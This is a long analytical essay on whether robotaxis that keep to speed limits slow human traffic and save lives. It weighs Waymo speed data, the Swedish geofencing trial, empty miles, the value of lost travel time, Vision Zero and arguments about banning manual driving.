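| Human drivers who would exceed the limit | Chance that all ten cars ahead would, without robocars | The same with 5% robocars |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 80% | 11% | 6% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
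| 100% | 100% | 60% |

Robocars that keep to the limit should therefore have the biggest effect on streets where nearly everybody breaks it.

Borsos, Horváth, Nagy and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Potential Impacts of the Speed Compliance Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a two-lane street in Győr, Hungary, with a 30 km/h limit outside a kindergarten. They filmed 80 cars on that stretch, which averaged 42 km/h, and the slowest did 28. In the simulation, adding automated cars lowered the average speed there, however much traffic there was. Heavy traffic alone brought compliance with the limit up to 60%, and only automated cars raised it further, eventually to 100%. On a neighbouring stretch with a 50 km/h limit, where people already drove at about 42, the automated cars made hardly any difference to compliance.

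This fits the arithmetic, but the simulation's averages include the automated cars. If half the cars are automated and obey the limit, compliance is at least 50% even if they don't influence other drivers. Like many traffic models, the simulation also assumes that automated cars don't change how people drive. A few studies contradict that assumption, according to *Driving behavior in mixed traffic in combination with variable speed limit*.

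### What would full compliance save?

The best estimate of how much safer roads could be if drivers obeyed speed limits comes from *Potential Safety Benefits Associated with Speed Limit Compliance* (2025), by Campolettano, Kusano and Victor, who all work for Waymo. On two dry weekdays in September 2024, they used the sensors on Waymo's cars to measure speeds on surface streets in Phoenix and San Francisco, excluding streets where congestion was slowing traffic. This gave them over a million observations, each of one vehicle on one stretch of road.

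Researchers found that 33% to 49% of human drivers were speeding, 10% to 23% were more than 5 mph over the limit, and 2% to 8% were more than 10 mph over.

Campolettano and his colleagues then replaced the human drivers' speeds with those of Waymo's own cars on the same streets, to represent a city where everybody obeys the limit. They applied the Exponential Model to each band of speeds separately instead of to the average. This is sensible because slowing one driver from 45 mph to 30 prevents more harm than slowing three drivers from 35 to 30, even though the average falls by the same amount.

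| | Estimated reduction if everybody kept to the limit |
|---|---|
| Serious injuries, by type of road | 18% to 30% |
| Deaths, by type of road | 27% to 43% |
| Deaths on all the streets studied | 30%, or 82 lives a year |

Of the 82 lives, 75 would be saved in the Phoenix area and 7 in San Francisco. The study left out roads with a 40 mph limit and roads with limits of 50 mph or more, which had about 52% of the fatal collisions in the two areas. Saving 82 lives would therefore cut all road deaths there by only about 14%, though compliance with speed limits on the faster roads would presumably save more.

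The 30% may be optimistic. Federal records list speeding as a factor in 28% of fatal collisions in the Phoenix area, so in the model, compliance prevents slightly more deaths there than the records link to speeding. Police probably miss many drivers who were only a few miles per hour over the limit. But some people killed in crashes with a speeding driver would have died even if that driver had obeyed the limit.

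A bigger problem for the slow-robocar argument is that the estimate assumes full compliance and does not measure whether a Waymo slows other drivers down. The researchers measured oncoming traffic to avoid that question.

If robocars made up 5% of traffic and didn't affect other drivers' speeds, their lower speed would save about 5% of 82, or 4 lives a year. If each robocar also kept two human drivers within the limit at any moment, 15% of traffic would comply, which would save about 12 lives a year. The number might be somewhat higher, because fast drivers are the most likely to catch up with a robocar.

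The same reasoning applies to the imaginary city at the start, where robocars drove 10% of the miles and the human injury rate fell by 10%. If full compliance with the speed limit would cut injuries by about 20%, human drivers would have to slow to the limit for half of their miles to get a 10% fall. Each robocar would have to hold back four or five human drivers on average. That could happen on a busy street with one lane each way, but it's hard to believe across a whole city with multi-lane avenues, quiet side streets and empty roads at night.

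### A field test in Sweden

The closest thing to a real test took place in 2024 in the Swedish town of Enköping, with human drivers. About a hundred vehicles, including city buses, garbage trucks, delivery trucks and cars used by home-care workers, had speed limiters that worked inside a mapped zone in the town centre, a technique called geofencing. During the trial, the municipality's traffic planner, Maurizio Freddo, said that a small number of vehicles keeping to the limit would be enough to slow other traffic, according to *Geofencing pilot in national news broadcast by TV4* (2024) by CLOSER, the transport research organisation that managed the project.

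*Successful results in trials with geofencing in Enköping* (2024), from the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute (VTI), reports no measured difference in the speed of traffic in general. Christian Howard, who led VTI's part of the work, said this was because the speed-limited vehicles made up only about 3% of traffic, and that earlier studies suggested as much as 50% might be needed to affect other traffic.

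The result counts against Freddo's prediction, but it can't rule out a small effect. Suppose the limiter slowed each vehicle fitted with it by 5 km/h on average. If those vehicles didn't affect other drivers, the average speed of all traffic would fall by only 0.15 km/h. If each one also slowed two other vehicles by the same amount, the average would fall by 0.45 km/h, which is still easy to miss. Buses are also a poor substitute for robotaxis because they stop often, which gives drivers behind them a reason and a chance to pass.

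VTI had earlier simulated a road past a hospital. Its *Speed limited by geofencing can save lives* (2024) says that a fairly large share of vehicles needed the limiter to improve compliance. According to Campolettano and colleagues' account of the simulation, the speed that 85% of vehicles do not exceed fell measurably once 10% of vehicles had the limiter, but it came close to the limit only once more than 70% had it.

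Neither figure shows that the limited vehicles influenced the others. If 70% of vehicles have a limiter and half of the other drivers speed, only 15% of all vehicles are speeding, so the 85th percentile speed is at the limit even if the limited vehicles slowed nobody else down. But if nearly all the human drivers in the simulation would otherwise speed, an 85th percentile at the limit with 70% of vehicles limited would imply some influence.

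### How people drive around automated cars

No published study seems to compare speeds or injuries across a whole city before and after robotaxis arrived. Until recently, such a study would have been pointless in most places because robotaxis made up so little of the traffic. Figures from Campolettano and colleagues imply that people drive about 14 billion miles a year on the Phoenix streets they studied. Waymo's cars drove 20.9 million miles there in 2024, or about one mile in 700. Even a fleet five times as big would account for less than 1% of the traffic.

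San Francisco is a better place to look. The same method gives a little over 1 billion miles of driving a year on its 25 and 30 mph streets. In the last three months of 2024, Waymo's cars drove in the city at an annual rate of about 23 million miles, or about 2% of that total. The share is probably higher now. But a before-and-after study would need to separate the effect of robotaxis from the effects of new speed cameras, changes in policing and ordinary variation.

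Waymo could answer a narrower question much sooner, which is whether its cars slow the drivers directly behind them. Its cars record the vehicles around them, so it could compare the speeds of cars following a Waymo with those of cars following human drivers on the same street at the same hour. It could also check whether the car behind speeds up again once the Waymo turns off the street, which would help show whether the driver had only been blocked or had changed habits.

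Researchers have mainly used such recordings to study following distances. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) summarises several studies in which people followed automated cars more closely than human-driven ones, including a test with an automated Chevy Bolt at Texas A&M University. It also reports that people drove more steadily behind automated cars, but according to Alhuraish and colleagues, research on Waymo data shows less steady driving. Some researchers doubt that the automated car's driving explains the shorter distances, and suggest that the distance depends on how much the person behind trusts the technology.

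Drivers might follow closely because they want to go faster and can't, but they could equally be relaxed because they trust the car ahead to drive smoothly. Their following distance doesn't show how fast they would have gone otherwise. If robocars do slow people down, shorter gaps would cancel part of the benefit.

The study of people cutting in ahead of Waymos is more informative about speed. The typical driver who cut in was going 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, compared with 3.8 km/h faster when people cut in ahead of human-driven cars. The drivers cutting in ahead of Waymos were evidently passing them instead of matching their speed. Many of the cut-ins happened on fast roads, where there is usually a lane to pass in. But Alhuraish and colleagues looked only at people who cut in, so we can't tell how many others stayed behind.

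A simulator study from November 2026, *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, gives some evidence on whether people adapt as automated vehicles become more common. In virtual reality, 63 drivers, mostly young university students, drove along a three-lane motorway where automated trucks made up 20% to 80% of the other traffic.

| | 20% automated trucks | 80% automated trucks |
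|---|---|---|
| Share of following time spent behind a truck | 8% | 48% |
| Share of following time less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead | 28.5% | 18.1% |

The drivers kept a safer distance on average when there were more trucks, but only because they were behind a truck more often and left more room behind trucks than behind cars. They did not follow either kind of vehicle differently as the share of trucks rose. There was no detectable change in their speed, their travel time, or how often they came within 1.5 seconds of hitting the vehicle ahead.

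This is mild evidence against the idea that people pick up new habits from automated traffic, at least within an hour. It's weaker evidence about slow robocars, because the experiment wasn't designed to test slow vehicles and the drivers could overtake. Every truck was automated, so the study can't separate the effect of automation from the effect of following a 15-metre vehicle. Other researchers have found that on real roads people follow light trucks and vans more closely than cars, which is the opposite of what happened in the simulator.

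### Frustration and habits

Drivers held up by a robocar may not stay slow. In Streetsblog SF, Marcel Moran quotes a New York Times report that "it's not fun to be stuck behind a Waymo" for people who like to go slightly over the speed limit. The Times expected more robotaxis to cause more frustration, as Georén had in 2016.

Frustrated drivers who try to make up the lost time could end up in more danger than if they had never met the robocar. Suppose a driver who would otherwise do 30 mph spends a mile behind a robocar at 25 mph and loses 24 seconds. To make up that time over the next mile, they would have to do 37.5 mph. According to the coefficient for individual drivers from the Australian studies, their crash risk would be 31% lower on the first mile and 74% higher on the second, and so 22% higher over the two miles together.

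There's no evidence that people do this after following a robotaxi, and traffic lights would often prevent it. Many drivers probably go back to their usual speed, in which case they keep the benefit of the slow mile. But the example shows why researchers would need to measure speeds both while drivers are behind a robocar and after they get away from it.

A lasting change of habit would help far more than obstruction, because it would slow people even with no robocar nearby. Moran hopes for this, but his explanation of why Americans speed gives little reason to expect it. He argues that people drive 10 mph over the limit because they know the police rarely ticket anyone for less. If so, robocars wouldn't change the reason people speed. Georén's comparison with police cars in KTH's article has the same weakness, since drivers slow down near a police car to avoid a fine, and a robotaxi can't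 fine them.

People also judge what speed is normal by the cars around them, so their habits might still change if a large share of traffic kept to the limit. But if robocars made up 5% of traffic, drivers would see 19 human-driven cars for every robocar and would still mostly follow the example of other human drivers.

The little evidence from Waymo's own cities shows no change in other drivers' speeds so far. Campolettano and colleagues say the speeds they measured in September 2024 were consistent with what Waymo had found the year before in slightly different areas. But robotaxis were still too rare then for this to be much of a test.

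### Smoothing traffic waves

Experiments on traffic jams show more clearly that a few cars can change how many others drive. A stop-and-go wave begins when one driver brakes and the driver behind reacts late and has to brake a little harder. The slowdown grows as it moves back through traffic, until drivers far behind stop for no reason they can see. A car that leaves a larger gap can absorb the wave by slowing gently, so the drivers behind it don't have to stop.

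*A multi-class non-local macroscopic model with time delay* (Ciaramaglia, Goatin and Puppo, 2025) cites experiments in which automated cars damped these waves while making up only about 5% of the traffic, as long as they were evenly spaced. If they bunched together, more of them could be needed. The human drivers didn't need to cooperate or even know what was going on, which is good evidence that obstruction works when people have to stay behind the car ahead.

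But the experiments were about flow, and removing the stops can leave the average speed unchanged or even raise it. The evidence that Ciaramaglia and colleagues cite doesn't cover injuries. Smoother flow might well prevent some rear-end crashes, since the earlier study of freeways in Orange County found the highest crash rate in heavy congestion. However, crashes in slow, dense traffic tend to be mild, and if traffic moves faster once the waves are gone, the remaining crashes could be more severe.

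The automated cars in these experiments also had an external control system designed to steady the traffic. Cars designed simply to carry passengers may make it less steady. In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) used recordings of real automated and human-driven cars to work out how each follows the vehicle ahead, then simulated mixtures of the two. In most of the conditions they tried, automated cars were more likely than human drivers to amplify slow changes in speed. When the automated cars bunched together, the disturbances built up into slow-moving waves that travelled back through the traffic.

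Ciaramaglia and colleagues found in simulations that automated cars made traffic more stable, but they assumed that these cars look far ahead and react instantly. Lyu and colleagues based their simulations on how real automated cars drove, so their result is a better guide to the cars now on the road. Neither model includes crashes, and Lyu's also leaves out lane changes, the main way human drivers get past a slow car.

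### How slow are real robotaxis?

In the data from Campolettano and colleagues, Waymo's cars were slower on average than human drivers on the same streets, and their speeds clustered at or just below the limit. According to Sherwood News, Waymo lets its cars go slightly over the limit in situations such as changing lanes, and has them go below it near construction work.

Waymo's cars have become less timid in other ways. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told The Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive", because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. One San Francisco driver followed two Waymos as they changed lanes together in a tunnel. Others described cars that accelerated the moment a light turned green, and police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn.

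This doesn't mean that Waymo has given up its speed policy, since the complaints were about turns, starts and lane changes. A Waymo that starts promptly and then drives at the limit delays people less at junctions but just as much between them. It might even be better at keeping the drivers behind it to the limit, because they have less reason to pass a car that starts and turns promptly.

On freeways, a robotaxi that kept to the speed limit would be much slower than many other cars. In a 2022 survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which Campolettano and colleagues cite, nearly half of drivers said they had gone more than 15 mph over the limit on a freeway in the past month. But freeways have several lanes, so most drivers could pass the robotaxi. Waymo's cars don't affect freeway speeds now, because the company stopped using freeways in November 2026.

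Tesla's robotaxis, by contrast, exceed the speed limit to match traffic, according to Tesla influencers who took part in their limited launch and were cited by Sherwood News. The influencers consider this safer because it doesn't disturb the flow. In the supervised system that Tesla sells to car owners, the "Max Speed Offset" setting also lets the car exceed the limit by a chosen percentage to match traffic. Koopman objected to letting computers put other people at risk by breaking traffic rules. He added that an autonomous car doesn't face the tickets or jail that might deter a person.

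We can estimate how much this matters from speeds measured in Phoenix and San Francisco. A robotaxi that keeps to the limit could slow the 33% to 49% of drivers who exceed it. One that drives 5 mph over the limit could slow only the 10% to 23% who go faster than that. It would still restrain the most dangerous drivers, but only to 5 mph over the limit.

On a street with one lane each way, a Waymo that keeps to the speed limit holds everyone behind it to the limit, including Tesla robotaxis. On a wider road, a Tesla that matches the speed of traffic could change lanes and pass the Waymo, as a human driver would.

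## Could more driving or lost time cancel the gain?

If robotaxis crash half as often per mile as human drivers but drive twice as many miles, the number of crashes stays the same. Cheap robotaxis could increase driving because they travel empty between rides and because people use them for trips they would otherwise have skipped or taken by bus.

### Empty miles

California makes robotaxi companies report how far their cars drive with and without passengers. Abdelhalim, in *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, analyzed 86 million miles that Waymo's cars drove there between August 2023 and December 2025. The cars carried a passenger for only 54% of that distance. The share rose from 36% in the first month to between 55% and 57% in mid-2025, then levelled off.

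Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles from July to September 2026 had no rider, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Waymo drove 18% more miles but gave 3% fewer rides. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was sending cars into new areas before opening those areas to riders.

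Uber and Lyft drivers also travel without passengers. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* gives a comparison from the Hunter College study that questioned Waymo's record on serious injuries. Waymo's cars in California drive 1.71 miles for every mile with a passenger, compared with 1.49 for Uber and Lyft cars in New York. Waymo's total is 14.8% higher, and its empty miles alone are 45% higher (0.71 compared with 0.49). Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* incorrectly reported the 14.8% as Waymos spending nearly 15% more time driving around empty.

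Much of that gap may come from comparing different cities, because the next passenger is usually closer in a dense city. Fleisher (2026), Waymo's manager of policy research, makes this objection in *Waymo Speaks* and says that roughly 40% of all ride-hailing miles are empty. If so, ride-hailing cars drive 1.67 miles for each passenger mile, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

New York has less room to park, however. Waymo's cars spend an estimated 58% of their waiting time parked in California, and the Hunter College researchers calculate that each percentage point less would add 1.5% to their empty miles. According to Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo’ Traffic* (2026), 2,000 robotaxis would add 293,800 miles a day to New York's traffic if they replaced no existing taxi trips. If they replaced Uber and Lyft rides one for one, the increase would be only about 38,000 miles a day, based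 on the study's ratios. If they could park for only 25% of their waiting time, they would add roughly another 62,000.

Fleisher proposes letting robotaxis wait at the curb. At Waymo's request, researchers at two University of California campuses modeled this and found that it cut empty miles by more than 60%. Waymo's cars already park between many rides, so the reduction from today's level may be smaller. But Waymo has a reason to cut empty miles, because it pays for all of them itself.

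### How much extra driving would cancel the gain?

If automated cars did all the driving, the growth in miles that would cancel their advantage is

*growth = cut in crash rate ÷ (1 − cut in crash rate)*

It is harder for a robotaxi fleet to avoid raising injuries while most people still drive. A robotaxi drives 1.71 miles for each passenger mile, so it adds 71% to the distance even when its passenger would otherwise have driven the same route. The last column of the table gives the share of passenger miles that must replace private driving to keep injuries from rising. The other rides are assumed to replace walking, public transport or staying at home, and so to remove no traffic.

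| Cut in crash rate per mile | Growth in all driving that cancels it | Share of robotaxi passenger miles that must replace private driving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | Even 100% is not enough |
| 20% | 25% | Even 100% is not enough |
| 50% | 100% | 86% |
| 68% | 213% | 55% |
| 80% | 400% | 34% |

Waymo probably has 50% to 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than people driving in the same places, but whether extra driving cancels that gain depends on what its rides replace. A California study of human-driven ride-hailing, summarised by 48 Hills, tracked the trips of 9,600 people. More than half of the ride-hailing trips replaced public transport, walking, cycling or carpooling, or created new vehicle miles. If only half of Waymo's passenger miles replaced private driving, its cars would need a crash rate at least 71% below the human one to avoid adding injuries. They may achieve that.

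Replacing an Uber ride with a robotaxi is much easier to justify, because Ubers also drive some miles empty. By the study's ratios, the robotaxi would need to be only 13% safer per mile for the switch to reduce crashes. Open Plans puts Waymo's injury-crash rate about 67% below that of New York's for-hire drivers. After allowing for the extra empty miles, Waymo would still have 62% fewer injury crashes for the same passenger travel.

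It is unclear how many Uber rides Waymo replaces. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) followed 268 Uber users who started using Waymo. Their Uber trips fell by 13.8%, compared with 13.2% among people who never tried Waymo, while their total ride-hailing trips rose. This suggests many of the Waymo rides were in addition to their Uber trips, though some may have replaced trips in their own cars. These people chose to try Waymo and already used Uber heavily, so they are a poor guide to how later customers will behave.

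Forecasts for whole road networks are less worrying. Lopez (2026) reports in *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag* that Naz and Mattingly combined earlier studies and found that automated cars increased miles driven by an average of 5.95%. The increase was 5.3% for shared cars and 6.9% for private ones. If automated cars did all the driving and halved the number of crashes per mile, 5.95% more driving would mean 47% fewer crashes instead of 50%.

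In *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, Riggs (2026) objects that such forecasts come mostly from simulations, which assume that people will travel more when travel is easier. He points out that the empty share of Waymo's miles fell from about 63% to 44% after 2023. Real data are preferable to simulations, but the latest quarterly figures from California show the empty share rising again, which reverses part of that improvement. Even with the extra empty driving, Hubbard reports that Waymo's collisions per ride fell by roughly 29% in the same quarter.

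City totals are not yet enough to answer this question. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* notes that San Francisco had 26 traffic deaths in 2023 and 27 in 2025, and that injuries rose from 2,896 to 2,907. It calls the rise in injuries 2.6%, but the correct figure is 0.4%. Waymo's cars drove about 2% of the miles on the city's slower streets in late 2024, so even if they were much safer, the effect on city totals would have been too small to see.

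### Do people take more risks around cautious cars?

Risk compensation means behaving less carefully because something makes you feel safer. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, predict that drivers will cut in front of driverless cars, or refuse to give way, because they know the cars will yield. They also expect pedestrians to step out in front of the cars. They think the problem with pedestrians is harder, because it would remain even if people no longer drove, and nobody could justify programming cars to hit people who cross in the wrong place.

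They offer no measurements. Researchers have since recorded drivers cutting in closer to autonomous cars and following them at shorter distances. This could be risk compensation, although drivers may simply find a smooth, predictable car easier to follow.

There are anecdotes about pedestrians taking more risks around autonomous vehicles, such as the teenagers who tried to throw themselves under a shuttle, but little measurement. Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians than its benchmark predicts, so if people are stepping out in front of them more often, the cars have mostly avoided injuring them. People who get used to stepping out in front of robotaxis might also do it to human drivers, and Waymo's record wouldn't include the resulting crashes. That seems unlikely to be common while nearly every approaching car has a human driver.

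### What is the lost time worth?

Slow robocars delay their passengers and the people stuck behind them. Economists compare this lost time with lives saved by putting a dollar value on both. The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) uses $14.2 million for a death prevented, in 2025 dollars. The figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks, not the worth of a particular person. For example, a million people would each pay $14.20 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of dying.

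The federal transport department bases its value of time on a percentage of hourly income. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists the federal value for local personal travel as $21.80 an hour. Dividing the value of a life by this figure makes one life worth about 651,000 hours of travel time, or 74 years of continuous travel.

Suppose that a robotaxi fleet drives 100 million miles a year at 25 mph on streets where people would drive at 30, so each mile takes 24 seconds longer. The robotaxis carry 0.8 passengers on average, counting empty miles, and each one holds back two human-driven cars with 1.5 people in each. Human drivers have one death per 80 million miles, and the robotaxis have half that rate. The Exponential Model predicts 47% fewer deaths for a 5 mph drop in speed.

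| | Robotaxis | Cars held behind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours lost | 533,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,533,000 |
| Value of those hours | $11.6 million | $43.6 million | $55.2 million |
| Deaths avoided | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Value of those deaths avoided | $4.2 million | $16.8 million | $21.0 million |

On these assumptions, the lost time is worth more than the lives saved. The number of drivers held up behind slow cars hardly affects this result, because each one adds to both the time lost and the lives saved.

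The result depends mainly on the assumed delay of 24 seconds a mile. On a street with traffic lights, a driver who goes faster often just waits longer at the next red light. If people lost 9 seconds a mile instead, the costs and benefits would be about equal. The example also leaves out injuries. Even with the full delay, the benefits of the slower speed would cover its costs if the injuries avoided were worth 1.6 times as much as the deaths avoided, or if the street had one death per 30 million miles.

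Slowing only the drivers who speed is a better trade-off. Universal compliance with the speed limit would save an estimated 82 lives a year on the Phoenix and San Francisco streets that Campolettano and colleagues studied. At the official values, those lives are worth 53 million hours. People drive about 15 billion miles a year there, so compliance would be worthwhile unless it delayed cars by an average of more than 8.5 seconds per mile, assuming 1.5 people per car. If four in ten drivers slowed from 40 to 35 mph, the average delay across all cars would be about 5 seconds per mile. There's also a good argument for ignoring some of that lost time, since these drivers gained it by breaking the law and putting other people at risk.

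Passengers can avoid the delay by choosing a faster car. Waymo's average ride in California is 4.25 miles, so driving at 25 mph instead of 30 would add less than two minutes, worth about 60 cents at the official value of travel time. Few people would switch to Uber for that, but more might on longer trips. Waymo's rides in California averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August 2026, when its freeway service was suspended or only partly restored, and 357,000 in September. Hubbard notes that the dip coincided with the freeway pause, although summer holidays may also have contributed.

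Losing riders to human-driven cars can lead to more deaths as well as less revenue. Suppose that a robotaxi is half as dangerous as a human driver and that slowing down cuts its remaining risk by a quarter, to 37.5% of the human level. If more than a fifth of its riders switched to human-driven cars, the slower service would leave people at greater risk overall than the faster one.

### Vision Zero

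In 1997 Sweden adopted Vision Zero, the goal of eliminating deaths and serious injuries on the road, and many cities have since copied it. Its central principle is that nobody should trade life and health for other benefits, such as faster journeys. Planners who follow it set speeds according to the impact a human body can survive, which usually means about 20 mph where cars mix with pedestrians, rather than weighing lives saved against delay as a cost-benefit analysis would.

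The two approaches would therefore lead to different conclusions about the robotaxis in the example. Critics of Vision Zero usually object that it can't be followed literally, because any moving traffic carries some risk and cities have limited money for making streets safer. Cities still have to decide which street to fix first, and counting lives saved per dollar is a sensible way to do that. But Vision Zero has an important advantage over adding up everyone's time, because it doesn't allow a few seconds saved by each of millions of drivers to justify a pedestrian's death.

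### Deploy early or wait?

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation used a model to compare allowing automated cars onto roads once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They varied how quickly people would adopt the cars and how quickly the cars would improve. Early deployment saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios, in some cases hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

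Suppose that automated cars do a tenth of American driving, on roads that would otherwise have 40,000 deaths a year. Cars that are 10% safer would save 400 lives a year, or 4,000 over a ten-year wait for better ones. Cars that are 80% safer would save 3,200 lives a year. If experience on the road makes the safer cars available a year sooner, early deployment saves another 3,200 lives. But if an early disaster delays them by more than 15 months, early deployment causes more deaths overall. The case for early deployment therefore depends heavily on how the public and regulators respond to crashes like Cruise's.

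Extra driving could easily cancel a 10% safety gain. A private automated car that is 10% safer per mile but drives 6.9% more would do only 4% less harm. A robotaxi that is 10% safer per mile but drives 1.71 miles per passenger mile would do 54% more harm than the private car it replaced. A company would also struggle to prove a 10% gain, because it would take billions of miles of driving to demonstrate even a 20% reduction in fatal crashes.

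Sparrow and Howard question whether self-driving cars would be fair to careful drivers. A small group of young or reckless drivers causes most road deaths, so a car can be safer than the average driver and still be more dangerous than most drivers. Careful people who switched to it would take on extra risk for somebody else's benefit. A philosopher who thinks we should never use one person merely to help another might want to wait until the car is safer than most drivers, or even the best one. Sparrow and Howard think governments should count total lives instead, and they expect cars to improve quickly from being safer than the average driver to being safer than the best.

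### Should people stop driving?

Sparrow and Howard conclude from the usual safety argument that human driving should become illegal once driverless cars pose less risk to other people. In their view, anyone who drove after that would endanger others unnecessarily, as a drunk driver does now. They also argue that selling driverless cars is unethical while the cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

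Sparrow and Howard expect the courts to push people away from manual driving. Someone injured by a person who had switched off a safer automated system could sue that person for negligence, or sue the manufacturer for including a steering wheel at all. Insurers would also charge more for human driving. Sparrow and Howard consider an immediate ban on manual driving politically unrealistic because people keep their cars for years. They suggest requiring new cars to drive themselves without a manual option, or banning manual driving in any car that can drive itself.

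Sparrow and Howard's argument is strong if the two cars make the same trip at the same speed. But someone who drives slowly for two miles to the shops may endanger other people less than a robotaxi that comes five miles to collect them. Sparrow and Howard expect driverless cars to make more and longer journeys, and cite an estimate that people who can't easily drive now could add as much as 14% to travel. A ban on human driving would leave everyone dependent on a few companies' software, so an outage like the one in San Francisco could strand a whole city. No company yet has a record that would justify banning human drivers on rural roads, in snow or on freeways.

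The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids propose a milder change, which is to make people drive more like robots. Speed limiters could keep human drivers to the limit, and alcohol interlocks could stop a drunk person from starting the car. Engineers often discuss the reverse, making automated cars behave more like people, for example by letting them exceed the speed limit when the rest of the traffic does. Nyholm and Smids think it is wrong to copy a dangerous and illegal habit.

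Nyholm and Smids argue that a speed limiter removes only the physical ability to speed, because nobody has a legal or moral right to do it. This is their reply to the objection that limiters take away drivers' freedom, which a Canadian truck driver raised in court after the authorities ordered him to use one. They also argue that once automated cars are a safer option, drivers should either switch to them or accept extra precautions. This seems more reasonable than a ban, because it targets the dangerous parts of human driving and leaves the rest alone.

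### Slowing traffic without robots

If the aim is slower traffic, robotaxis are a roundabout way to get it. Cities and governments have more direct tools.

| Measure | Whom it slows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limiters | Drivers of the cars that have them, and anyone stuck behind | Drivers can override many of them |
| Speed cameras | Every driver near the camera | Some drivers speed up again afterwards |
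| Speed humps and narrower lanes | Every driver on the street | Cities must rebuild streets one by one, and humps delay ambulances |
| Robotaxis that keep to the limit | Their passengers, and anyone stuck behind | They are a small share of traffic and add empty miles |

A car with a limiter that its driver can't override should slow the traffic behind it just as a law-abiding robotaxi does, but without the empty miles. A government can also choose to fit limiters to the cars of people repeatedly caught driving far above the limit. This would slow the most dangerous drivers first, whereas a robotaxi slows whoever happens to be behind it. Since 2024, all new cars in the European Union have had to include a speed-assistance system, but drivers can override it or switch it off. Sparrow and Howard suspect that the public resists limiters because they take something away from the driver, while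 a driverless car offers something in return.

Speed cameras, unlike robotaxis, can get a speeding driver fined. A Cochrane review by Wilson and colleagues (2010) found 11% to 44% fewer fatal and serious crashes near cameras. Street design can slow drivers without fines or their cooperation, even on empty roads at night, when there may be no robotaxi nearby. A lower speed limit can also slow drivers across a whole country, as it did in Wales.

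None of these measures stops a sober driver from looking at a phone or running a red light, so robotaxis could still prevent crashes. Slower streets would also make robotaxis' own crashes less severe, so a city doesn't have to choose between these measures and robotaxis.
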